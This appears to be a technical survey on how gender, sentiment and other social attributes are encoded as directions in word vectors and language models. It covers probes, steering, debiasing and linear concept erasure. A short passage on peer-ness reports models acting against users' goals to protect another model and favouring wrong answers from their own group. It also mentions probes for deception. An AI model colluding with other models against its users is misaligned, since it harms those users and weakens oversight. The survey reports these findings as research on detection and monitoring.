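# Linear representations of gender, sentiment and other social attributes in language models

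## What it means for a social attribute to be a direction in a model

A language model estimates which piece of text comes next, computing long lists of numbers along the way. Researchers can often tell from those numbers whether a passage is positive or negative in tone, or whether the user is a man or a woman. Frequently, they need only multiply each number by a fixed weight, add up the results, and see whether the total is high or low. The weights define a direction in the space of possible lists. Moving along it raises the total, and moving at right angles to it leaves the total unchanged. This is the basic sense in which a model has a "gender direction" or a "sentiment direction".

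The linear representation hypothesis is the broader idea that models encode concepts as directions. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. Researchers therefore need separate evidence for each social attribute.

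### From text to activations

Models work on tokens, short strings of characters from a fixed vocabulary. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and converts to the identifiers 359, 71 and 66291. The identifiers carry no meaning. For each one, the model looks up the token's embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, and all later computation starts from these embeddings.

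The lists then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, has 24 layers and uses a list of 2,880 numbers for each token (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025, *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*). Each layer has two parts. The attention module brings in information from other tokens. For example, the list for "bat" may begin with traces of both the animal and the sport, then lose those of the animal if "baseball" came earlier in the text. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each token's list separately.

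Both parts add their results to the list they started from. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write the update as

new list = old list + attention output + MLP output.

The residual stream is the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. An activation is that list for one token at one layer, so the activation at layer 14 is the embedding plus everything the layers up to that point have added. Directions are a natural thing to look for because layers add to the stream, and their attention modules and MLPs read from it using weighted sums. If an early layer adds roughly the same list of numbers whenever a text turns hostile, a later layer can detect the addition with a weighted sum.

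Researchers rarely expect to find gender in a single number of the residual stream, such as the 412th. The stream's arithmetic gives no individual position a special role, so a concept can lie along any combination of positions.

### Finding a direction

A linear probe is a classifier of the form

score = w·h + b,

where h is an activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and w·h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. The constant b sets the threshold. A positive score puts the example in one class and a negative score in the other. To build a probe, researchers run the model on texts whose labels they know, save the activations (often those of the last token), and look for a good w and b.

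Logistic regression is the usual way to fit w and b. It converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and adjusts w and b to give the labelled examples high probabilities for their true classes, normally with a penalty that keeps the weights small. The difference of means requires no fitting. It is the average activation of one class minus the average activation of the other. If the examples come in pairs that differ only in the attribute, the subtraction cancels whatever the pair has in common, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

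Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Class A contains (2,1) and (3,2), and class B contains (0,1) and (1,0). The class means are (2.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 0.5), so the difference of means is (2,1). Using this difference as the weights, the weighted sum for (3,2) is 2×3 + 1×2 = 8. The sum is 5 for the other member of A, and 1 and 2 for the two members of B. The average sum is 6.5 for A and 1.5 for B, and the midpoint is 4. With w = (2,1) and b = −4, the probe classifies all four points correctly.

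Logistic regression can give a different direction for the same points. When a straight line separates the classes perfectly and the penalty is very small, it tends towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between them, which here is (1,1) with a threshold of 2. The two directions are about 18 degrees apart, and both classify the points perfectly. In real models the agreement varies. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the two methods' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.99 for compassion in a Llama model and 0.80 for honesty in a Qwen model, where the two classes overlapped more.

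The standard measure of a probe's success is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, as in the four-point example, where every A outscores every B. The AUC does not depend on the choice of threshold.

### Three claims that need different evidence

"The model has a gender direction" can mean that gender is linearly decodable, that a single direction carries most of the information about gender, or that the model uses the direction to produce its output. Writers often switch between these meanings without saying so.

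An attribute counts as decodable only if a probe can predict it on examples the probe wasn't trained on. Success on the training examples is weak evidence, because a linear probe in a 2,880-dimensional space can perfectly separate 2,881 examples with any labels, as long as the examples are in general position. A probe that succeeds on new examples may still be detecting something correlated with the attribute. As a safeguard, Barez and colleagues recommend training a second probe on random labels and reporting how much better the real probe does. Another safeguard is to test on examples where the attribute appears without its usual correlate, or the correlate without the attribute.

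Kim and Lee (2026) tested all three claims in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, a study of "a" and "an". They first asked whether the embeddings of three small models record if a word begins with a vowel sound. They trained a logistic regression probe on words where spelling and sound agree, such as "apple" and "banana", and tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". A probe that had learned only spelling would have got every exception wrong. Theirs got 41 of 41 right in the Llama model, 39 of 41 in Qwen and 49 of 50 in Gemma.

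To test whether one direction carries most of the information about an attribute, researchers remove that direction and train a new classifier on what remains. In the two-dimensional example, subtracting from each point its component along (2,1) leaves the four points on a single line, with the members of A at 0 and 0.2 and those of B at −0.2 and 0.4. Both members of A now lie between those of B, so no threshold separates the classes. When Kim and Lee removed their direction, the new classifier's cross-validated accuracy was between 38% and 52%, no better than chance, whereas the original's had exceeded 99.8%. By contrast, when Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly removed a direction and fitted another in *Caught in the Act*, they found 20 directions that encoded deception in one model and nearly 100 in others. A probe for deception can therefore be extremely accurate, as theirs was,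 even when no single direction encodes deception on its own.

Testing whether a model uses a direction causally requires an intervention. Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to activations while the model generates text. Activation patching means replacing an activation, or its component along one direction, with the value from another input. In the toy case, steering the B point (1,0) by one full step of (2,1) takes it to (3,1), well inside A's region. Patching in only the component of (2,1) along the direction gives (2.2, 0.6), whose weighted sum is 5, the same as that of (2,1). In a real model, the test is whether the output then changes as the attribute would change it. Kim and Lee created artificial tokens whose embeddings differed only along the consonant-vowel direction, and placed them in a translation prompt. Because the tokens were new, the models could not have memorised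 which article each one takes. As Kim and Lee moved a token from the consonant end to the vowel end, the models' preference shifted from "a" to "an".

Many attributes that can be decoded from a model do poorly on tests of causal use. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny two-layer models to close nested brackets. Nesting depth was decodable, but on the harder versions of the task, removing the depth direction did not reduce accuracy, while blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner reduced it by 97 percentage points. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in a much larger model, Qwen3 14B. A probe could often recover the category a thing belongs to, but the directions it found had only weak control over the words the model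 predicted.

The distinction between what a probe can decode and what the model uses can also apply to the parts of a single probe. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the direction of a truthfulness probe in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model into many smaller components. Of the 100 components with the most weight in the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 that the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive to. Removing shared components flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equally sized set that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing a random set flipped 1%.

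A direction that detects an attribute well can be poor at steering it. Suppose the first number in an activation is the attribute plus some noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). But the class averages differ only along (1, 0), so steering along the probe's weights also changes a number that has nothing to do with the attribute. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found this pattern in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. It compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. The best probes reached AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, but for truthfulness they shifted the model's answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference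 of means. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) found a larger gap when it tried to stop a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from using external tools. A probe with a perfect AUC left average tool use at 1.235, compared with 0.235 for a difference of means whose AUC was 0.945.

Intervention experiments also have limits. A model may store the same information in several places, so it may have been using one copy even if removing that copy changes nothing. In the bracket models, further experiments indicated that the depth and distance directions helped to steer attention, although removing them had little effect. Successful steering shows that a direction is enough to change the output, but not that the model depends on it. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a direction reliably switched the language in which models wrote, but removing it did not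 fully erase the information about which language they were using.

### Attributes of a text, a person and a pair

Sentiment is a property of a text, so Sadeghi and Becker could label 2,000 Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops as positive or negative without considering who wrote them or who was reading them.

A conversation may mention several people, so a probe for the user's gender has to respond to the user's gender and not to anyone else's. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti therefore put decoys in their training prompts, in which a user states her own gender, race and class and then mentions someone whose attributes differ. Without such decoys, a probe might only detect the word "woman".

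Some attributes, such as being siblings, rivals or equals, describe a relation between two parties. Peer-ness, a model's judgement that another party is its peer, is one of these, and the model itself is one of the two parties. The description "a GPT model" refers to a member of the same family if the model processing it is a GPT model, and to an outsider if it is a Llama. A probe that detected only the label "GPT" would give the same score in both cases.

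The word "peer" is itself slippery. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, apply it to every other participant in their experiments and elsewhere reserve it for members of the model's own group. At least four senses need separating:

- **Same kind.** The other party is also an AI, as opposed to a human.
- **Same group.** The other party shares a narrower membership, such as a model family or an arbitrary team label.
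- **Equal status.** Neither party supervises, instructs or evaluates the other.
- **A history of cooperation.** The two have worked together before, and the model has some record of it.

One of these senses can easily apply without the others. A second copy of a model that grades the first copy's work is of the same kind and in the same group, but not an equal. A human colleague on a long project may be an equal with a shared history but a different kind of thing. A model could have a clear internal signal for one of these senses and none for the rest, and a probe trained on examples that mix them would not show which one it had detected.

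This question matters in practice because models increasingly work alongside other models, and they treat other parties differently according to who they are. Soffer and colleagues found that models adopt a wrong answer more readily when it comes from their own group, and *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* documents models acting against their users' goals to protect another model. If such behaviour depends on a judgement that the other party is a peer, activations might show that judgement even when the model's written output does not mention it. Decodability would be enough for a developer who only wanted a warning, because a signal can predict the behaviour without helping to produce it. A developer who wanted to change the behaviour by editing the signal would need evidence that the model uses it.

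## Gender and sentiment in word vectors and early neural networks, 2013 to 2019

Researchers first looked for social attributes as directions in word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers. Unlike an activation, a word vector does not depend on the sentence, so "bat" has a single vector for both the animal and the sport. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, introduced two fast ways to learn such vectors, which they soon released as word2vec. In one, a simple network averages the vectors of the four words before a gap and the four after it, and learns to predict the missing word. In the other, called skip-gram, the network takes one word and learns to predict words up to ten places away. Neither method needs labels for meaning. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors because they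 have to support similar predictions.

### Analogies as arithmetic

Mikolov and other colleagues had already found that king − man + woman gives a vector close to that of "queen". The usual explanation is that woman − man is a step from male to female, and that taking the same step from "king" leads to "queen".

Suppose each word had only three numbers, with man at (0,0,3), woman at (0,1,3) and king at (4,0,0). Then king − man + woman is (4,1,0). If queen were also at (4,1,0), the arithmetic would be exact. With real vectors, the result almost never matches a word exactly, so the method returns the word with the highest cosine similarity to it. If queen were at (4,2,2) instead, its similarity to (4,1,0) would be 0.89, but king's would be 0.97, so king would be the nearest word. The method would still return queen, because Mikolov and colleagues excluded the three input words from the search.

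"Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space" (2013) tested word vectors on 19,544 analogy questions of 14 types, including capital cities, plurals and male-female pairs, and counted synonyms as mistakes. Skip-gram vectors with 1,000 dimensions, trained on 6 billion words of Google News, answered 65.6% correctly. The paper also tried averaging the differences of ten example pairs instead of using one pair, which is equivalent to subtracting the mean vector of one side of the pairs from the mean vector of the other. This raised the best models' accuracy by about ten percentage points.

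Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, showed how much this success depended on excluding the question words from the possible answers. When Linzen ran the same questions on other word2vec vectors and allowed every word as an answer, the nearest word was the starting word ("king" in the example) in 93% of cases. Even with the question words excluded, some correct answers had little to do with the step. For plurals, returning the nearest neighbour of the starting word was right 70% of the time, and taking the step in the opposite direction was right 45% of the time.

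A line of algebra shows why the unrestricted test is so hard. For vectors of length 1, "queen" beats "king" only if

(queen − king)·(woman − man) > ½‖queen − king‖²,

where the double bars mean the length of a vector. If the two differences are equally long, they must lie within 60 degrees of each other. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) traces the failures to this requirement: the differences are not similar enough to support the arithmetic. They may still have a good deal in common. Two differences 70 degrees apart would fail, yet random directions in a space of 300 dimensions are nearly always much closer to perpendicular than that. A gender direction needs only a component that many male-female differences share.

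### The gender subspace and debiasing

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues looked for that component in 300-dimensional word2vec vectors trained on Google News (*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, 2016). They kept 26,377 common words and phrases and scaled each vector to length 1. Then they chose ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as she-he, woman-man, daughter-son and Mary-John. A single pair would have been unreliable because words have other uses. For example, "man" is also an exclamation and a verb.

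Bolukbasi and colleagues combined the pairs using principal component analysis. Applied to the ten differences d₁ to d₁₀, it finds the direction g of length 1 that maximizes the sum of the squared projections, (d₁·g)² + … + (d₁₀·g)², then the best direction perpendicular to g, and so on. The first direction explained most of the variance in the ten differences, far more than any other. Ten random vectors would have spread the variance much more evenly. The researchers took g as the gender direction, though they noted that the pairs' differences are not parallel and that gender could need a subspace of several directions.

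They also projected occupation words onto the simpler difference she − he. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the female end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" at the male end. The projections had a rank correlation of 0.51 with American crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was, and 0.81 with projections in a second set of vectors, trained on web pages with a different algorithm, GloVe. The ordering was therefore not specific to one newspaper archive or training method.

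Debiasing then took two steps. Neutralising applies to words that should have no gender, such as "nurse". It subtracts the component along g and rescales the remainder to length 1:

new w = (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖.

If the first number is the gender component, neutralising turns the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) into (0, 1, 0). Equalising applies to pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", which should differ only in gender. It gives both words the average of their non-gender components, then gives them gender components of equal size and opposite sign, keeping each vector at length 1. The pair (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.69, 0.6, 0.4) and (−0.69, 0.6, 0.4). After both steps, a neutral word such as "babysit" is equally close to "grandmother" and "grandfather".

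To measure the effect of debiasing, Bolukbasi and colleagues generated pairs of words whose difference was nearly parallel to she − he, and asked ten crowd workers whether each of the top 150 reflected a gender stereotype. A majority said yes for 19% of the pairs before debiasing, including sewing-carpentry and nurse-surgeon, and for 6% afterwards. Debiasing preserved pairs that ought to differ by gender and barely changed scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogies.

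The analogy in the paper's title is weaker evidence of bias than it appears because, as Linzen had identified, the query excludes the question words as possible answers. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, repeated the queries with those words allowed. "Man is to computer programmer as woman is to" then gave "computer programmer" instead of "homemaker", and the same query for "doctor" gave "doctor". Accuracy on the test by Mikolov and colleagues fell from 74% to 21%. Bolukbasi and colleagues' pair generator had a similar restriction. It could never propose doctor-doctor, because the difference between a word and itself is zero and has no direction. This restriction applied equally before and after debiasing, so the fall from 19% to 6% still indicates a real change. The occupation projections do not depend on it, and Nissim and colleagues accept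 from other evidence that word vectors encode human biases.

### The sentiment neuron

Sentiment first appeared in a much more compact form. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) at OpenAI trained a language model on 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion bytes of text. The model was a recurrent network, a design that preceded the transformer. It read one byte at a time, usually a single character, and was trained only to predict the next one, using a list of 4,096 numbers to summarize the text so far. Training took about a month on four graphics processors and used no labels marking reviews as positive or negative.

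Radford and colleagues then ran the model on labelled reviews and fitted a logistic regression to its final list of 4,096 numbers, using a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. One of the numbers stood out. On film reviews from IMDB, its values formed two separate humps, one for negative reviews and one for positive. A threshold on this number alone classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier with access to all 4,096. One number was therefore nearly sufficient, but Radford and colleagues did not test how well a classifier could do with only the other 4,095.

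Radford and colleagues also intervened on the unit, an early case of what researchers now call steering. They fixed it at +1 or −1 at every step while the model generated reviews. At +1 the model produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced complaints about broken products and wasted money. Every negative sample contained negative sentences, but some also contained praise, possibly because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The paper gives samples but no success rate, so the experiment shows that the unit affects the output without measuring how strongly.

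A single neuron, or unit, is a direction with a weight of 1 at one position and 0 everywhere else. Researchers can find such a direction by inspecting the 4,096 numbers one at a time, but this could miss a direction like g, whose weights are spread over many positions.

Whether a network stores an attribute in a single position of its vectors depends partly on the network's arithmetic. Word2vec compares vectors only through weighted sums, so rotating all of its vectors together would leave every prediction the same, and no position has a special role. The recurrent network used gates, which multiply the carried numbers one position at a time, so rotating the vector of those numbers would change what the gates do. Radford and colleagues suggested that this may encourage the network to keep a concept in a single position. They also thought sentiment was unusually useful for predicting the text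 of reviews, and warned against expecting the same result from a model trained on novels. The residual stream of a transformer lacks such gates, so later work on transformers looked for a sentiment direction.

The model's training data limited its performance on other kinds of text. On Yelp reviews, where hospitality and atmosphere matter, a classifier using the values of all the model's units improved little after about ten labelled examples. With all 598,000 examples, it reached 95.22% accuracy, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier based on common words and phrases.

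### Gender, race and class against a survey

Sociologists meanwhile began using word vectors for measurement. In *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018) examined whether positions along such directions match what people think about everyday things. They built a gender axis by averaging the vector differences of word pairs such as man-woman and he-she, and built class and race axes the same way from pairs such as rich-poor and black-white. Each axis used six to ten pairs. In the vectors learned from Google News, "softball" and "tennis" fell on the feminine side of the gender axis, "hockey" and "boxing" on the masculine side, and "soccer" close to the middle.

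For comparison, they asked 398 Americans on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to rate 59 items on scales from 0 to 100. The items were occupations, foods, clothes, vehicles, kinds of music, sports and first names. A typical question was how feminine or masculine a steak is. Researchers later reused this survey to test language models from 2025.

Correlations between the survey averages and the projections varied with the attribute and with the text behind the vectors:

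| Source of the word vectors | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Google News | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Common Crawl web pages | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Google's collection of books, 2000 to 2012 | 0.78 | 0.17 |

For class, the correlations were between 0.40 and 0.60. Gender was therefore the easiest of the three to recover, and it could be recovered from all four sources. Kozlowski and colleagues offered several reasons for the weaker results on class and race. Survey respondents disagreed more about both, and the chosen word pairs may have captured class less well. For race, the book vectors also had only four usable word pairs instead of six, because the text had been converted to lower case.

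Kozlowski and colleagues also checked the order of items within each category. When respondents clearly rated one item higher than another, the Google News vectors put the two in the same order more than 80% of the time in most categories. On race, the agreement was 100% for first names but 51.8% for clothing, where respondents saw little difference between items. An axis that orders strongly associated items accurately can thus do little better than chance on weakly associated ones.

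An association can match the survey and still be inaccurate. The word vectors and the respondents both placed techno towards the white end of the race axis, although music historians trace it to Black artists in Detroit in the 1980s. Sociologists study such associations, and Kozlowski and colleagues saw little reason to remove them.

The gender axis accounted for only 0.57% of the variance across all words in the Google News vectors, the race axis for 0.48% and the class axis for 0.47%. An average direction in this 300-dimensional space accounts for 0.33%, and the most any direction could account for was 3.65%. This is compatible with Bolukbasi and colleagues' finding that one direction explained most of the variance, because they measured only the differences within ten gendered word pairs.

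### Gender after the gender direction

If the gender direction accounts for so little of the space, removing it should leave most distances between words almost unchanged. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that these distances still reflected gender after debiasing. They examined the debiased vectors of Bolukbasi and colleagues and those of GN-GloVe, a 2018 method by Zhao and colleagues. GN-GloVe trains new vectors so that gender information collects in the last number of each vector, which users can then drop.

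Gonen and Goldberg excluded words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother", then took the 500 words that leaned most towards "he" before debiasing and the 500 that leaned most towards "she". They split these words into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points without using labels. For the vectors debiased by Bolukbasi and colleagues, the groups matched the words' original gender lean with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. For GN-GloVe the accuracy was 85.6%, compared with 100% for ordinary GloVe vectors.

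With two groups, k-means assigns each word to the group with the nearer average, so the boundary between them is linear. A single weighted sum of a word's vector coordinates could therefore still separate at least 92.5% of these 1,000 words by gender lean, even though they all now scored zero on the direction that Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed.

This can happen because words keep many of their old neighbours. After debiasing, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg counted how many of a word's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male. Across a list of professions, the correlation between this count and the profession's original gender lean was 0.747 before debiasing and 0.606 afterwards. For GN-GloVe, the correlation fell only slightly, from 0.820 to 0.792.

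Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier on 1,000 gender-leaning words and tested it on 4,000 others. It got 88.88% right on the debiased vectors of Bolukbasi and colleagues, down from 98.25%, and 96.53% on GN-GloVe, down from 98.65%. This classifier could draw curved boundaries, so its scores do not measure how accurately a linear probe would have classified new words.

Some of what remained after debiasing may reflect subject matter. The words that had leaned most strongly female included "petite" and "breastfeeding", and those that had leaned most strongly male included "rookie" and "training camp". Words about sport would group together even in a language with no gender stereotypes about sport. Bolukbasi and colleagues had noted that "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male but are similar for other reasons. They had also described indirect bias, such as "receptionist" being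 closer to "softball" than to "football", and reported that debiasing moved such words down the list of those closest to "softball".

Gonen and Goldberg argue that the practical danger remains whichever explanation is right. A program that screens job applications could learn to prefer words that men tend to use, without using the direction from "she" to "he". They see that direction as a way to measure a word's association with gender, not as the source of the association. Later erasure methods therefore tried to remove whatever a classifier could still use to predict gender, instead of a direction fixed in advance by a list of word pairs.

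## Removing gender from model representations, 2019 to 2026

By 2019, probes were reaching high accuracy on many properties of language, and researchers began to ask how much of that accuracy was due to the models and how much to the probes themselves.

### When high accuracy means little

Part of the problem is the limit described earlier: with activations of d numbers, a linear probe can fit any labelling of d + 1 examples in general position. The probe has d weights and one constant to choose, and it needs to satisfy only d + 1 equations,

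w·hᵢ + b = yᵢ,

where yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the example's label. General position guarantees that these equations have a solution. On a plane, for example, a straight line can split the corners of a triangle in any way, but it cannot separate one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other.

With more than d + 1 examples, a linear probe can no longer fit every labelling, but at 2(d + 1) examples it can still fit half of them. For example, a threshold on a line, where d is 1, can produce 8 of the 16 labellings of four points. With activations of 5,000 numbers, a probe can fit half of all labellings of 10,002 sentences, so it could reach perfect accuracy on a few thousand training sentences even if their labels were random.

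Testing on new sentences helps, but words recur, and a probe can do well on a new sentence by recognising words from the old ones. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how far this could go. They trained probes to assign one of 45 parts of speech to each word, using activations from ELMo, a language model that preceded most transformers. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might count as a verb in every sentence. A probe can succeed at this only by memorising which word has which tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

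selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its high accuracy was much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective, at 31.4 points.

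A control for a gender probe could give each first name a random label, so Mary and John might share one. If the probe learned these labels as easily as the real ones, its success at predicting gender might show only that activations identify names.

Low selectivity can also result from the activations rather than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model and found that it scored 74.48% on a control task with random tags. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. According to the paper, activations can contain the information needed to predict labels even when the labels are random. An activation that identifies a word precisely makes any label attached to that word easier to learn.

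Researchers still use control tasks, often adapting them to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when patched in. Whether patching worked depended partly on the activation's position in the reasoning, so one control shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, with AUC higher by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model.

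### Iterative nullspace projection

Controls help to establish that an attribute is decodable. Erasure asks what remains once the directions behind a probe's success are gone. Gonen and Goldberg had shown that removing one hand-picked gender direction left plenty behind. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore let classifiers choose the directions, in a method called iterative nullspace projection:

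1. Train a linear classifier, with weights w, to predict gender from the vectors.
2. Subtract from every vector x its component along w: new x = x − (w·x / w·w) w.
3. Train a new classifier on the new vectors and repeat, until no classifier does better than always guessing the larger class.

The second step multiplies x by the matrix P = I − wwᵀ/(wᵀw). Afterwards w·x is zero for every vector, so the old classifier can no longer separate the classes. The vectors x for which w·x = 0 form the "nullspace" of w. When the attribute has two classes, each round removes one more dimension.

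Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of learning a gender direction and removing it from GloVe word vectors, using the 7,500 most male-leaning words, the 7,500 most female-leaning words and 7,500 neutral ones. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%. Learning the directions helped, as did removing more of them. Accuracy was 54.4% after ten rounds, but 80.7% after removing ten directions taken from word pairs such as she-he.

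The method also passed one of Gonen and Goldberg's tests, because k-means no longer grouped words by gender. It did less well on their test of neighbours, where the correlation between a profession's original gender lean and that of its nearest neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. A neural network with one hidden layer could still recover gender with 85.0% accuracy, which the method is not designed to prevent.

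A second experiment used 393,423 short biographies from the web, labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. A classifier predicted professions from the vectors of BERT, an early transformer. For each profession, Ravfogel and colleagues compared how often the classifier was right about men and about women. After 300 rounds of erasure, the typical gap between the genders fell from 0.184 to 0.095, while accuracy on professions fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

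### Why one direction can be enough

The number of rounds does not reliably show how many directions an attribute occupies. In the earlier example, the activation is (a + n, n), where n is noise and the attribute a is now 1 for texts about women and −1 for texts about men. Projecting out the best probe's direction, (1, −1), leaves (a/2 + n, a/2 + n), so half the attribute remains, now in both numbers. A second round would project out (1, 1) and remove everything left, including the noise.

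The difference of means is (2, 0), and projecting it out once gives (0, n), which contains no trace of the attribute. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reported a similar result in the GloVe experiment. Projecting out one difference of means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds had, and it changed words' nearest neighbours less. The longer procedure scored better on a test of associations between names and stereotyped words, but most of its effects appeared after linear classifiers had already failed. The paper gives this as a reason to doubt that the extra rounds were removing subtler forms of bias.

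Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, approached the problem as a game. One player chooses a projection P that removes k directions, and the other fits the best linear classifier θ to what remains:

min over θ, max over P of Σ loss(yᵢ, θ·Pxᵢ).

Training adjusts the classifier to reduce prediction error and the projection to increase it. For classification, the method allows partial removal of directions during training and alternates small updates to the classifier and the projection. For linear regression on centred data, the paper's exact solution is to remove the direction of the covariance between the vectors and the attribute, Xᵀy. With two classes, this points along the difference of means. Nullspace projection would instead start by removing the direction of the regression weights, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. In the example above, the two directions are (1,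 0) and (1, −1).

Linear erasure succeeds when no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess. *LEACE* (2023), named after its method, least-squares concept erasure, shows that this happens if and only if every class has the same mean activation. The result holds for any convex loss, including the one used in logistic regression.

The proof in one direction is short. The average score of a class is w·(class mean) + b, so equal class means give equal average scores, whatever w is. For a convex loss, the average loss over a set of scores is never lower than the loss at their average. Replacing every score with the shared average therefore gives a constant guess whose loss is no higher.

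In the other direction, suppose the means μ₀ and μ₁ differ, and a fraction p of examples belongs to class 1. Start with the best constant guess and all weights at zero. The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the weights is then

p(1 − p)(μ₀ − μ₁).

This isn't zero, so a small step along μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss. Equalising the means is therefore both necessary and sufficient.

LEACE equalises the means with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. Write δ for the difference of means, μ for the overall mean and Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in an activation vary together. For two classes, and when Σ has an inverse, the formula reduces to

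new x = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

The fraction estimates how much of the attribute an activation contains, and the formula subtracts that amount along δ. In the example, (a + n, n) becomes (n, n), which removes the attribute and keeps the noise in both positions. Ordinary projection would also have deleted the noise from the first position.

Even when the guarantee holds, a linear classifier can still predict gender better than chance. Suppose that after erasure, three men score 0, 0 and 3, and three women each score 1. Both groups average 1, but a threshold of 0.5 classifies five of the six people correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUC, which depends on how examples rank, not on their average scores.

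It also distinguishes erasure across a whole dataset from erasure within each category of a task. For example, female nurses and male surgeons might score 1, while male nurses and female surgeons score −1. If the four groups are the same size, men and women have the same mean score, but gender can still be predicted perfectly from the score among nurses alone. Ravfogel and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2020, and in the biographies experiment they trained each round's classifier on a single profession.

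### Testing whether a model uses the attribute

A model can use gender only if its activations contain information about it, so removing all of that information would prevent the model from using it. Removing only what linear classifiers can find might not, because later layers are nonlinear and could still use what remains.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses a property by erasing it and measuring the effect on the model's predictions. They applied nullspace projection to BERT's final activations, which contain 768 numbers, and checked how often the model still predicted the right word. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions, since removing any directions might make the predictions worse. BERT's accuracy before removal was about 94%, because the input in this version of the test included the word it had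 to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

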